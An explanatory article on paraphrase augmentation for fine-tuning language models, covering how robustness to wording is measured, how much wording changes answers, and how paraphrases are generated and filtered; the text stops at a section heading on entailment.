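# Paraphrase augmentation in fine-tuning: robustness to wording, and when added variation becomes harmful noise

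## What is paraphrase augmentation, and what counts as robustness to wording?

Paraphrase augmentation adds reworded copies of examples to a language model's training data. A developer may start with a few hundred or a few thousand examples of a task, and another language model usually writes the copies. The aim is a model that gives the same answer however a user phrases the request. Results depend on which part of an example is reworded, how many copies the developer adds, whether the copies keep the original meaning, and what counts as "the same answer".

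### Fine-tuning and its examples

A language model acquires its general abilities by learning to predict text from a very large corpus. Fine-tuning is a later and much shorter round of training on examples of one task or subject. Each example pairs an input with the output the developer wants; NVIDIA's *Dataset Format Requirements* calls these fields "prompt" and "completion". OpenAI's *supervised fine tuning* guide sets a minimum of only ten examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100.

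Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the wanted answer more probable after the given prompt. It maximises the sum of log P(y_t | x, y_<t) over all examples and all positions t in the answer, where x is the prompt and y_<t is the part of the answer before position t. This sum does not separate the meaning of x from its wording. If a question occurs in only one phrasing, training can increase the sum just as well by tying the answer to that phrasing as by tying it to the meaning. *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* (2026), a study of language models that recommend products, cites this risk as its reason for varying the prompts.

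Full fine-tuning changes every weight, which uses a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, is the common alternative that uses less. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns only a correction, the product of two thin matrices B and A, so that the layer computes with W₀ + BA. The shared inner dimension of B and A is the rank. A rank-16 correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in full fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues cut the number of trained weights for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, by a factor of up to 10,000.

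It is still unclear how closely LoRA can match full fine-tuning. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* reports work at Thinking Machines Lab in which a well-configured LoRA matched full fine-tuning with about 67% of the computation. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures. These findings are compatible, because two models can score alike on a task and still differ internally. But LoRA settings can determine the result of an experiment on paraphrases. Chen, Tang and Sleeman (2026), in *Augmenting Datasets for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models Using Semantic Variations*, trained Llama 3 8B on reworded questions about ocean circulation. With their initial settings, the error on validation questions rose during training. They fixed this with a higher rank, a smaller scaling factor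 and larger batches.

### From N examples to N(1 + K)

*Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?* (2025) gives the usual definition of a paraphrase: a text rewritten in different words or structures whose meaning stays the same. Chen and colleagues set out the arithmetic of adding such texts to a training set. Start with N question-answer pairs, generate K variations of each, keep the originals, and the new set has N(1 + K) pairs. Here is one invented pair with K = 3:

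| | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere? | Nitrogen |
| Paraphrase 1 | What is the most abundant gas in the Earth's atmosphere? | Nitrogen |
| Paraphrase 2 | The air around the Earth consists mainly of one gas. Which one? | Nitrogen |
| Paraphrase 3 | Name the gas that accounts for most of our planet's atmosphere. | Nitrogen |

In the ocean study, N was 399 and K was 19, which gave 7,980 pairs. If one paraphrase of a question goes into the training data and another into the test data, the test partly measures recall of an item the model has already seen. Chen and colleagues therefore kept all twenty versions of a question on the same side of the split, so the 4,680 training pairs came from 234 distinct questions.

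Paraphrase augmentation can also reword the answer. Chen and colleagues reworded the question and answer together. *Target-Side Paraphrase Augmentation for Sign Language Translation with Large Language Models* (2026) leaves the input unchanged, since it is a video of someone signing, and adds three rewordings of the written translation. The training set doesn't have to grow, either. *CoTinyVLA* (2026) describes a small robot-control model that learns from only 40 basic commands. Its developers wrote 20 paraphrases of each command. Each time an example came up in training, they replaced its command with a random paraphrase with probability 0.8.

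A paraphrase can reword either the input or the instruction. An *input paraphrase* rewords the individual question or text, as in the table above. An *instruction paraphrase* rewords the task description that accompanies every example. Choi (2026) studies instruction paraphrases in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, using a search task in which a model labels a passage "Relevant" or "Irrelevant" to a query. One test instruction begins "Does the passage answer the query?", and another is a version of the same request that runs to several sentences. The query and passage stay the same across instructions.

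A faulty instruction paraphrase spoils every training pair it accompanies, not just one pair as a faulty input paraphrase does. Rewording an instruction can also easily change the task by accident. One training instruction in that study asks whether the passage answers the query, and another adds that the passage must answer it "directly and substantially". A borderline passage could deserve different labels under the two instructions, so a difference between models trained on them is not purely an effect of wording.

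### Measuring robustness

If a test set contains several wordings of every item, the model's results form a grid of right and wrong answers, with a row for each item and a column for each wording. Measures of robustness to wording differ in how they summarise that grid.

*Average accuracy* is the share of right answers in the whole grid. It is the least informative measure of robustness to wording, because gains on some wordings cancel losses on others. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that average accuracy usually stays within about five points of the accuracy on the original wording, even where many individual answers flip.

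The *standard deviation across wordings* has two versions. Choi (2026) scores the model on the same test items with each instruction wording, then takes the standard deviation of those scores. This measure is called *instruction sensitivity*, and lower is better. If five wordings yield 70, 72, 74, 76 and 78%, it is about 3.2 points. *RoParQ*, by a different Choi (2025), takes the standard deviation over three wordings of each multiple-choice question, then averages it over all questions. The published score, XParaCon, is the negative base-2 logarithm of that average, so higher is better. An average deviation of 0.25 gives a score of 2, and one of 0.125 gives 3.

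*Worst-case accuracy* counts an item as correct only if the model answers every wording of it correctly. Faghih and colleagues call this reliable capability, and Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, call it Robust Accuracy. Both also report *any-accuracy*, which counts an item as correct if the model answers at least one wording correctly. A wide gap between the two means that the model can often produce the answer, but only for some phrasings.

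Worst-case accuracy falls as the number of wordings rises, even if the model stays the same. If a model had an independent 95% chance of answering each wording correctly, it would get all the wordings right 77% of the time with five wordings and only 36% of the time with twenty. Worst-case figures from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used about the same number of wordings. The number can also vary within one study. Yu and colleagues generate eight paraphrases of each question and discard those that a judge model considers changed in meaning, so the test is stricter for questions that keep more paraphrases.

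*How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger, 2024) defines *paraphrase consistency* as the probability that a model gets two wordings of the same problem both right or both wrong. If θ is the share of a problem's wordings that the model gets right, its consistency on that problem is θ² + (1 − θ)², and its overall score is the average over problems.

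Two models can both score 80% on a two-label task but differ in consistency. Model A is right on 80% of the items in every wording and wrong on the other 20% in every wording, so θ is either 1 or 0 for each item and the model's consistency is 1.0. Model B is right on each item in 80% of its wordings, so θ is 0.8 for every item and the model's consistency is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

| | Model A | Model B |
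|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Worst-case accuracy (five wordings) | 80% | 0% |
| Any-accuracy (five wordings) | 80% | 100% |
| Paraphrase consistency | 1.0 | 0.68 |

An ordinary benchmark with one wording per item would probably not tell these models apart, though they call for different remedies. Model A lacks something that no rewording supplies. Model B's errors all come from phrasing, which is the kind of error that paraphrase augmentation is meant to remove. Srikanth and colleagues make this exact by splitting the variance in correctness into a part between items and a part within items. The total here is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for both models. For A all of it lies between items and for B all of it lies within them, and consistency equals one minus twice the within-item part. (The formula treats the two wordings as independent draws from a large pool. Picking two different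 wordings out of only five would give B a consistency of 0.6.)

Whether instruction sensitivity reveals Model B's failures depends on how they are spread across the five instructions. If the same instruction fails on every item, the scores are 100, 100, 100, 100 and 0%, and the standard deviation is about 45 points. If the failures are spread evenly, each instruction scores 80% and the standard deviation is zero, although the model still fails every item under one of the wordings. Low instruction sensitivity therefore shows that no phrasing is much worse than the others overall, but not that individual answers are stable.

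The lowest possible consistency rises with a model's accuracy, from 0.5 for a model that is right half the time to 0.68 at 80% accuracy and 0.905 at 95%. Part of any rise in consistency after training may therefore come from higher accuracy, so the two numbers need to be read together.

Consistency also needs to be read alongside accuracy because a model can be consistently wrong. In *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, Flouro and Chadwick (2026) asked a small model for the largest planet in ten wordings and got various answers, including Jupiter. After they removed about a third of the model's weights, it answered "the sun" to six of the ten. Their measure records this as an improvement because it counts the share of wordings that receive the most common answer, whether or not that answer is true. *Explain-Query-Test* (2025) also scores agreement between answers, whereas Srikanth and colleagues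 count two answers as consistent if both are right or both are wrong. The two approaches give the same result when there are only two labels, since two wrong answers must then be the same. They can differ on open questions. A model that replies "Neptune" to one wording and "Saturn" to the next is consistent by Srikanth and colleagues' definition, because both answers are wrong, but inconsistent by Flouro and Chadwick's.

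In the extreme case, a model that labels every passage "Relevant" is perfectly consistent. All of these measures compare wordings that are supposed to mean the same thing, so a separate test is needed to detect *over-invariance*, in which a model keeps its answer after a small edit has changed the correct one.

Measured robustness also depends on which wordings are tested. A *held-out paraphrase* is a wording that did not occur in training, but it can still closely resemble the training wordings. *RetiJev* (2026), which studies small models that grade eye disease from written notes, adds one paraphrase per training case (K = 1) and tests on standard notes, paraphrases from the same generator, and paraphrases from a generator not used in training. A comparison model trained only on standard notes scored 99.6%, 83.0% and 78.1%, respectively. Only the third test can reveal whether a model has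 merely learned one generator's habits.

### Three things called noise

Rewording adds variation on purpose, and some of that variation does harm. The literature uses "noise" loosely for at least three separate faults.

*Meaning drift* is a change of meaning in a supposed paraphrase. If "Which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere?" becomes "Which gas in the air do people need most?", the attached answer, nitrogen, is wrong, and training pushes the model towards an error. Other changes of meaning leave the answer correct. Srikanth and colleagues use a looser standard, the label-preserving paraphrase, which allows "The man got a discount" to become "The man saved 10% with a coupon". The new sentence adds a detail but supports the same conclusion in the problem it belongs to. For training, the answer must still be correct, and whether it is depends on the task as much as on the two sentences.

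*Unnatural text* keeps the right answer but is unlike anything the model will receive in use: "Of the terrestrial atmosphere, the preponderant gaseous constituent is which?" Stilted or broken rewordings go against OpenAI's advice to make training prompts as realistic as possible. The label is correct, so the likely harm is wasted effort on phrasings that no user produces. An audit in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 6 of 400 generated paraphrases stopped mid-sentence, all of them rewordings of long arithmetic problems. A truncated problem may also have lost a number it needs, in which case it has drifted as well.

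A set of paraphrases is *redundant* when its members barely differ, even if each one is faithful and natural. The model then sees the same few items repeatedly and overfits them. The same audit generated two paraphrases of each question, but they were identical for 138 of 200 questions, so K was nominally 2 but effectively 1 for those questions. Exact repetition is the extreme case. When Chen and colleagues repeated 100 training questions until they had 3,000, validation error soon began to rise and did not recover, which did not happen with reworded copies. Such a run, called a *duplicate control*, shows how much of a gain comes from new wording and how much from more training on the same content. In this case, the duplicate-trained model's final answers were not much worse than those of the best paraphrase-trained models, so the rise in validation error did not lead to an equally large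 loss on the test.

The three faults need separate checks because a remedy for one can aggravate another. Keeping only rewordings very close to the original reduces drift but lets near-copies through, while requiring more variety removes near-copies but allows more drift. *Target-Side Paraphrase Augmentation for Sign Language Translation with Large Language Models* sets a lower limit on similarity to exclude sentences that have probably changed their meaning, and an upper limit to exclude near-copies. Neither limit detects stilted phrasing, and surface similarity is a weak guide to meaning. For example, changing "most" to "least" in the question about the atmosphere changes its meaning but leaves almost every letter in place.

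## How much does wording still change a model's answers, and does ordinary fine-tuning help?

Rewording a question now rarely moves a language model's overall score by more than a few points, but it still changes many individual answers. Ordinary fine-tuning, without paraphrased training data, removes much of this variation in small models. In larger models, fine-tuning's effect is harder to detect and can depend on which instruction the developer trained with.

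### How often answers change

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on factual questions and mathematics problems, each in several machine-written paraphrases. For each question, they compared a model's result on the original wording with its most common result across all wordings. The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the two differed. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 38.3% on the original wording of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 38.4% when scored by its most common result across wordings, but its mismatch rate was 13.9%.

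Some of these mismatches don't involve a correct answer. Results on factual questions could be correct, incorrect or not attempted. Qwen3 1.7B, a small open model, got only 1.1% of the SimpleQA questions right, yet its results conflicted across wordings for 47% of them, so most of those conflicts must be between a wrong answer and no answer.

On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the mismatch rate fell with model size, from 17.7% for the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion weights) to 4.1% for the largest (32 billion). Averaged over all four test sets, the Qwen3 models were also more accurate and more stable when they reasoned at length before answering, but considerable instability remained.

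Some apparent instability comes from faulty paraphrases. When Faghih and colleagues kept only the GSM8K paraphrases that GPT-5 also classified as equivalent, GPT-4.1-mini's mismatch rate halved, from 2.7% to 1.35%, while the smallest Qwen3 model's rate rose slightly, to 18.8%. The stricter sets also had fewer paraphrases per question (7.3 instead of 8.4), which may account for a little of the change. For a strong model on easy problems, bad paraphrases may therefore cause as many mismatches as real sensitivity to wording does, whereas nearly all of a weak model's mismatches come from real sensitivity to wording.

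Paraphrasing a question has little effect on most newer commercial models, but GPT-5 is an exception. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks in several ways and recorded the drop from the original wording to the worst variant of each type. Paraphrasing lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 0.38 points, open models' scores by 0 to 1.2 points and GPT-5's by 5.7 points. However, the researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which probably understates what it can do. Typos, split words and similar damage lowered every model's score more, by 6.5 to 9.4 points. Training on clean, machine-written paraphrases would not teach a model to cope with such errors.

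In two smaller checks, rewording also hardly changed the totals. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tests whether models attend first to a living being or to an object. Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded its 285 prompts, and two other models rejected 23 of the rewordings. The remaining 262 produced no statistically reliable shift in the behaviour of four models. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models use stored memories about a user, includes a comparison on 50 reworded cases. The rate at which Claude 4.5 Sonnet carried a memory into an unrelated subject went from 36% to 34%, a net change of one case, and the rate for Gemini 3 Pro went from 68% to 76%, a net change of four. Both checks compare only totals, so they don't show how many individual answers changed.

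Tests that rely on machine-written paraphrases probably understate how much the wording of real users matters. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o to write their paraphrases, and they point out that a language model may make a question easier by putting it into standard language. Srikanth and colleagues had already found something similar in 2024. They collected 7,782 human-written paraphrases of 1,000 reasoning problems, in which a model judges, for example, whether a new fact strengthens or weakens a conclusion, and had two models paraphrase the same problems. On three of their four datasets, the tested model was more consistent on the machine-written paraphrases than on the human ones, which departed further from the original vocabulary and grammar.

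Srikanth and colleagues' fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model from 2019, was right on 78% to 88% of the human paraphrases, depending on the dataset, with a paraphrase consistency of 0.86 to 0.92. Under the variance split from the previous section, wording accounts for 38% to 45% of the variation in its correctness, and differences between problems account for the rest. These shares are not directly comparable with results from stricter tests, because the paraphrases could add small details.

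### Is the variation in the model or in the scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the sensitivity to wording in earlier studies came from how researchers scored answers. In likelihood scoring, a common method for multiple-choice questions, the researcher computes how probable each option is as a continuation of the prompt and counts the most probable one as the model's answer, without having the model write anything. A prompt that invites a full sentence can make a bare "B" improbable, even if the model would have chosen B in a written answer. Exact matching has a similar fault, since it marks a correct answer wrong if the model phrases it unexpectedly.

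Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 versions of each benchmark's instructions. The versions differed in wording and in format, such as whether the options had letters or numbers. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the scores of Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote out its answers and a second language model judged them, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable across versions. For mathematics, the researchers used rules that recognise equivalent expressions, and the results were about as stable as the judge's. The remedy is therefore a scorer that recognises a right answer in any form, whether or not that scorer is a language model.

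Hua and colleagues also ran a human check. For each benchmark, annotators graded one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 versions. Across the six benchmarks, correctness was the same in all 12 versions for 73% of questions, which Hua and colleagues take as evidence that the instructions have little effect. But for the other 27%, at least one version changed a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the share was 48%. The models always chose the most probable next word, so random sampling doesn't explain the changes. On ARC-Challenge, correctness changed for 14% of the sampled questions, although Gemma-2's overall score hardly changed. The artefact explanation is therefore convincing for large swings in total scores but much less so for changes in individual answers.

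Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, found a related problem with the wording of answer options. They trained English and Spanish models from scratch on the same texts, with one set translated from the other, so both models had access to the same knowledge. On an easy set of science questions, likelihood scoring put the English 1-billion-weight model 5.3 points ahead. When the models wrote their answers instead, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%. Janeiro and colleagues propose giving every option up to six wordings and scoring it by the most probable one, which narrowed the gaps between their matched models. This is a sensible way to test what a model knows, but it can't measure robustness because it ignores every wording except the most probable one.

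Rewording an instruction can also change which label a model chooses. In *What Did I Do Wrong?*, Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024) gave models 30 rewordings of a classification instruction and measured how much the chosen labels varied. Their score is 0 if a model always picks the same label for a text and 1 if it picks every label equally often. Unlike instruction sensitivity, this score can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. On one task with three labels, Llama 3 70B scored 0.018 and Mixtral, another open model, scored 0.203.

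Some of this variation came from what the task description left unclear rather than from how it was phrased. In one dataset, the ten questions on which Llama 3's answers varied most all asked for dates, and the instruction did not make clear that dates belonged in the category "Number". After Errica and colleagues added a sentence to clarify this, the share of correct labels for those ten questions, across all 30 rewordings, rose from 51% to 86%. In a case like this, a developer needs to clarify the instruction before enlarging the training set.

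Scoring can also confuse a badly formatted answer with a wrong decision. Maiti and Chowdhury (2026), in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, asked eight open models to sort 4,000 news items into four categories and reply in JSON, a structured format that software can read. They ran the original instruction and three paraphrases three times each. Qwen2.5-7B chose the same category under the original and each paraphrase for 94% to 95% of items. It produced readable JSON 98.6% of the time with the original instruction, but only 31% with two of the paraphrases. In one example, the category was still right, but the model had left out the brackets around a list. Llama 3 8B failed in the same way on two paraphrases, while Mistral 7B produced readable JSON at least 96% of the time with all four instructions.

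The repeated runs show how much of the change in categories comes from wording. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same category in all three runs of the original instruction for 97.7% of items, so rewording added only about three points of disagreement. Olmo-3-7B was stable for only 34% of items even when the instruction did not change. Its low agreement between original and paraphrase, 20% to 35% of items, therefore seems to reflect general unreliability more than sensitivity to wording.

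Counting broken JSON as a failure exaggerates the problem when a person reads the reply, because the person needs only the category, but it is correct when a program has to parse the reply. A study of robustness should therefore report formatting errors separately from wrong categories. Otherwise, training that only teaches a model to close its brackets can be mistaken for better understanding of reworded instructions.

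### What fine-tuning with a single instruction does

Choi measured the same models before and after ordinary fine-tuning. The main task used MS MARCO, a collection of web search queries and passages. The training set had 5,000 queries, each with one relevant passage and one other passage, and every example in a run carried the same instruction. Choi trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with LoRA and repeated each run with three random seeds. The test used ten other wordings of the instruction. For each query, the model ranked 100 passages by how much more likely it was to answer "Relevant" than "Irrelevant". Choi scored each ranking from 0 to 1 by how well it placed relevant passages in the top ten.

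Before training, the smallest model's average score ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 depending on the instruction. The larger models were much steadier. Here is the instruction sensitivity of each model before and after training with either of two instructions, a short one and a detailed one:

| Model | Before training | After training, short instruction | After training, detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
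| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 (−71%) | 0.0299 (−67%) |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 (−57%) | 0.0152 (−54%) |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 (−31%) | 0.0189 (+50%) |

At the two smaller sizes, all four reductions are statistically reliable and come mostly from better results on the worst wordings. With the short training instruction, the 1.7B model's score on its worst test wording rose from 0.20 to 0.48, while its score on the best wording rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Average scores also improved.

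Likelihood scoring is less of a worry here than in the multiple-choice tests. The score depends only on the order of the passages, so it stays the same if a wording makes a model favour "Relevant" equally for every passage. Choi did not identify what the models learned, and some of the gain may come from learning the two-label task rather than from coping better with new wordings.

At 8B, neither change is distinguishable from zero. The confidence interval runs from −0.0151 to +0.0032 for the short instruction and from −0.0073 to +0.0166 for the detailed one. But the difference between the two trained models is reliable, at 0.0103 with an interval from 0.0021 to 0.0173. Choi can detect this difference because both models start from the same baseline and answer the same queries, so much of the uncertainty cancels in a direct comparison. A third instruction, also more detailed than the short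 one, gave nearly the same difference (0.0106), and both differences had the same sign in all three seeds.

The detailed instructions are stricter as well as longer, so either property could explain the effect, and the result doesn't establish that short instructions are better. The effect also doesn't clearly extend to other models of similar size. Gemma-2-9B showed a smaller difference in the same direction, with an interval that includes zero, and Mistral-7B showed none.

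In Choi's second task, sorting products from Amazon searches as relevant or not, the measured effect of training again depends on the scoring method. When Qwen3 8B wrote its label, instruction sensitivity rose after training, from 1.2 percentage points to 1.4 with one training instruction and 1.7 with another. When Choi instead took the label the model rated more probable, sensitivity fell from 1.4 points to 1.2 with the first instruction and stayed at 1.4 with the second. Invalid labels can't explain the disagreement, because the model wrote a valid one more than 99.8% of the time on average. But the differences are a few tenths of a point, and Choi gives no confidence intervals for them.

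The design of this test explains part of the rise. Unlike the MS MARCO test, it included the training instructions among its ten wordings, and each trained model did best on the instruction it had trained with, which widened the spread of scores. Recalculating the sensitivity from Choi's published scores without the training instruction turns the first written-label result from a rise into a fall, from about 1.2 points to less than 1. The second still rises, from about 1.2 to 1.5, so the two scoring methods still disagree there.

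In the same results, training with only the first instruction raised written-label accuracy by 5.5 points on that instruction and by an average of 1.1 points on the other nine. With only the second, the gains were 3.1 and 1.2 points. A developer who tests only with the training instruction would therefore overestimate the benefit for users who phrase the request differently.

Older experiments by Srikanth and colleagues seem to contradict the finding that fine-tuning makes small models less sensitive to wording. Paraphrase consistency rose with the amount of text used in RoBERTa models' initial training, from 1 million to about 30 billion words or word pieces, with the fastest rise in the early part of that range. But it fell as the fine-tuning set grew from 1% to 100% of the available examples. The models with the least fine-tuning were consistent only because they gave the same answer to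 every problem, so some consistency had to be lost once models began to tell problems apart. Choi's models, by contrast, could already follow instructions before the extra training. Another difference is that Srikanth and colleagues reworded the individual problems, while Choi reworded the instruction.

### The baseline for augmentation

Given these results, a study of paraphrase augmentation has to show that the augmented model beats one trained on the same original examples for a similar amount of time, using wordings that neither model has seen. If a developer fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B on Choi's search data with many paraphrased instructions and reached an instruction sensitivity of 0.0265, that would be a 71% improvement over the untuned model but no improvement over ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples.

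For larger models, one such baseline may not be enough. If an augmented Qwen3 8B had a sensitivity of 0.012, it would be 37% less sensitive than the model trained with Choi's detailed instruction but 40% more sensitive than the one trained with the short instruction. A study that used only the detailed instruction as its baseline could credit paraphrases with a gain that the developer would get by shortening the prompt.

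## How are paraphrases generated and checked before training?

A developer can make paraphrases by editing individual words, translating a text into another language and back, or asking a language model to reword it. None of these methods guarantees that the paraphrase keeps the original meaning, so the developer needs to check the results before adding them to the training set.

### Word-level editing

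Wei and Zou (2019), in *EDA*, proposed four random edits that need only a dictionary of synonyms. For each new copy of a sentence, the program picks one of the four at random. A setting called α controls the strength. In a sentence of l words, the program makes n = αl replacements, insertions or swaps, or else deletes each word with probability α. At α = 0.1, that is about one change in a nine-word question. Here are invented results for the question about the atmosphere:

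| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere? |
| Synonym replacement | Which petrol makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere? |
| Random insertion of a synonym | Which gas makes up air most of the Earth's atmosphere? |
| Random swap | Which gas makes Earth's most of the up atmosphere? |
| Random deletion | Which gas makes up of the Earth's atmosphere? |

EDA's synonym replacement doesn't check which sense of a word applies, so it can replace "gas" with "petrol" where "gas" means something else. In Wei and Zou's own example, "back roads" becomes "backward road". Deletion can remove the word on which the answer depends. Karimi, Rossi and Prati (2021) object to deletion for this reason, and their method, *AEDA*, only inserts punctuation marks. EDA can also return an exact copy of the original, because a word may have no synonym or a second swap may undo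 the first (*Probabilistic Linguistic Knowledge and Token-level Text Augmentation*, 2023).

Wei and Zou designed these edits for classifiers, such as those that sort film reviews into positive and negative. A negative review is often still recognisably negative after scrambling, but a scrambled question may no longer have an answer. To check that labels survived, they passed edited sentences through a classifier trained without augmentation and found that its internal representations stayed close to those of the originals. The representations could also stay close if the classifier missed a change of meaning.

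Pluščec and Šnajder (2023), in *Data Augmentation for Neural NLP*, call the probability that a method preserves a label its "safety". Safer methods don't always train better classifiers. In work they review, swapping and deletion helped more than the two synonym edits. They also report that EDA does poorly with pre-trained transformers, which include current language models, possibly because these models were already trained on so much variation. EDA is therefore mainly of historical interest here.

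### Back-translation

Back-translation uses two translation models, one for each direction. In *QANet*, Yu, Dohan and colleagues (2018) translated each English sentence into French, kept the five most probable translations, and then did the same for each of those back into English, which gave 25 candidates. The question about the atmosphere might become "Quel gaz constitue la majeure partie de l'atmosphère terrestre ?" and return as "Which gas constitutes the major part of the terrestrial atmosphere?" The result is correct but a little formal because it keeps some of the French phrasing.

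Their task was reading comprehension, where the answer to each question is a phrase copied from a passage. They replaced each sentence of the passage with a random candidate paraphrase but left the question unchanged to avoid accidentally altering its meaning. Replacing a sentence could remove the answer phrase, so a program searched the new sentence for the words that shared the most two-letter sequences with the start and end of the old answer. It rejected the candidate if no words were close enough.

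In one example, "Department of Pre-Professional Studies" became "Department of Preparatory Studies" in both the passage and the answer. Because the two still match, a model can learn from them how to find an answer in a text, but a model meant to learn facts about the university would learn a false name. *QAGAN* (2022) avoids this by skipping any paraphrased passage that no longer contains the original answer text, although this also discards passages where the answer was reworded correctly.

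Back-translating through more languages produces more distinct paraphrases. *Data Augmentation for Biomedical Factoid Question Answering* (2022) discarded results identical to the original and kept 4,901 new examples with French alone and 15,593 with French, Spanish and German.

### Prompting a language model

The prompt can be as simple as "Paraphrase this text or sentence 5 times:", the basic instruction in *Effects of diversity incentives on sample diversity and downstream model performance* (Cegin, Pecher and colleagues, 2024). Many developers add constraints. The prompt in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) forbids negations and requires questions to remain questions. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* withheld the correct answer from the generator in its audit, so the generator could not copy it into the question.

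Specific constraints seem to work better than general ones. In *Mind the Language Gap*, Buscemi, Lothritz and colleagues (2025) reworded templates such as "Are {GENDER1} better than {GENDER2}?", into which a program inserts words like "men" and "women". Models sometimes switched to the singular, which produced "Is a men better than a women?" A general request to preserve grammatical number didn't reliably prevent this. Determining whether the template was singular or plural and stating that in the prompt worked much better.

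A developer can request several paraphrases in separate calls or as a list in one reply. Separate calls often repeat the model's most likely rewording. If that rewording has a probability of 0.8, two calls will both return it 64% of the time. This explains the many identical pairs in the audit described earlier, where their share reached 96% on a control set of arithmetic questions.

When a model writes paraphrases as a list, each one depends on those before it, so the model can avoid repeating them. This reduced duplicates in experiments on other tasks. In *Ladders in Chaos* (2026), a second translation of the same text was a duplicate about 90% of the time with separate sampling and almost never with sequential sampling, although duplicates became more common in later rounds of sequential sampling. In *The Road Less Traveled* (2025), 500 separate calls on a simple path-generation task produced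 only 11 distinct paths, while calls that asked for ten paths returned ten different ones.

The same dependence can make later paraphrases less natural. A short question has only a few natural rewordings, and once those are listed, the next paraphrase has to use rarer words ("Which vapour predominates in the terrestrial envelope?"), an odd construction or a slightly different meaning.

There is little direct evidence on how soon this happens. In *ChatGPT to Replace Crowdsourcing of Paraphrases for Intent Classification* (2023), ChatGPT was told to avoid certain words that were prominent in earlier paraphrases. It used banned words in 167 of 1,950 paraphrases when three words were banned and in 331 when six were, but a manual check found that every paraphrase still expressed the right intent. Cegin and colleagues tested a similar ban and two other ways to increase variety, with five paraphrases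 per prompt. They checked half the results by hand and found none whose meaning had changed.

Both studies used broad labels, such as a news story's topic or a voice command's purpose, which tolerate loose rewording. A list of five is probably safe for tasks like these, but that doesn't show that a list of twenty is safe for exact questions.

Other prompts are designed to get variety without a long list. *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (2025) uses a numbered menu of techniques, such as replacing words with synonyms, and specifies which one to use for each paraphrase. Models sometimes make a different type of change from the one requested. This was by far the most common error in a human review of ChatGPT's output in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), but only 17% of those errors changed the meaning,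 so most of the results were still usable paraphrases.

### Similarity limits

The cheapest check measures how much of the original text survives. *Target-Side Paraphrase Augmentation for Sign Language Translation with Large Language Models* averages four measures of overlap in letters and words, and it keeps a paraphrase only if the average lies between 0.3 and 0.95. One of the four is the number of different words that the two sentences share, divided by the number that occur in either. Here is that measure for four rewordings of "Which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere?":

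| Rewording | Is "nitrogen" still correct? | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Which gas makes up least of the Earth's atmosphere? | No | 0.80 |
| What is the most abundant gas in the Earth's atmosphere? | Yes | 0.38 |
| Name the gas that accounts for most of our planet's atmosphere. | Yes | 0.33 |
| The air around the Earth consists mainly of one gas. Which one? | Yes | 0.27 |

On this measure alone, the 0.3 limit would reject the last question, which is faithful, and keep the first, which is wrong. A minimum score is good at removing off-topic text, but it also removes heavily reworded paraphrases. A strict maximum to exclude near-copies, like the word overlap of 0.65 in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026), would also remove the "least" question, but only because so few of its words have changed.

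Embedding similarity compares texts as vectors, long lists of numbers produced by an embedding model. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, a·b / (|a||b|). Texts on the same subject tend to get similar vectors even if they share few words, so a claim and its denial can score high. The calculation doesn't check whether one statement is true whenever the other is. The score is also the same whichever text comes first, so it can't distinguish a paraphrase that adds a detail from one that omits a detail.

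A high average similarity score is weak evidence that paraphrases kept their meaning. *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025) treats cosine similarities of 64% to 72% as a sign that reworded mathematical statements kept their meaning, but one altered condition can make a theorem false without changing the score much. Score ranges also differ between embedding models. Nguyen (2026), in *VWEN*, found that one model gave genuine Vietnamese paraphrases scores of 0.95 to 0.99, too high to tell them from duplicates. BERTScore, which compares two texts word by word using embeddings, depended so heavily on shared vocabulary that a threshold of 0.8 would have removed every heavily reworded pair.

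### Entailment in both directions

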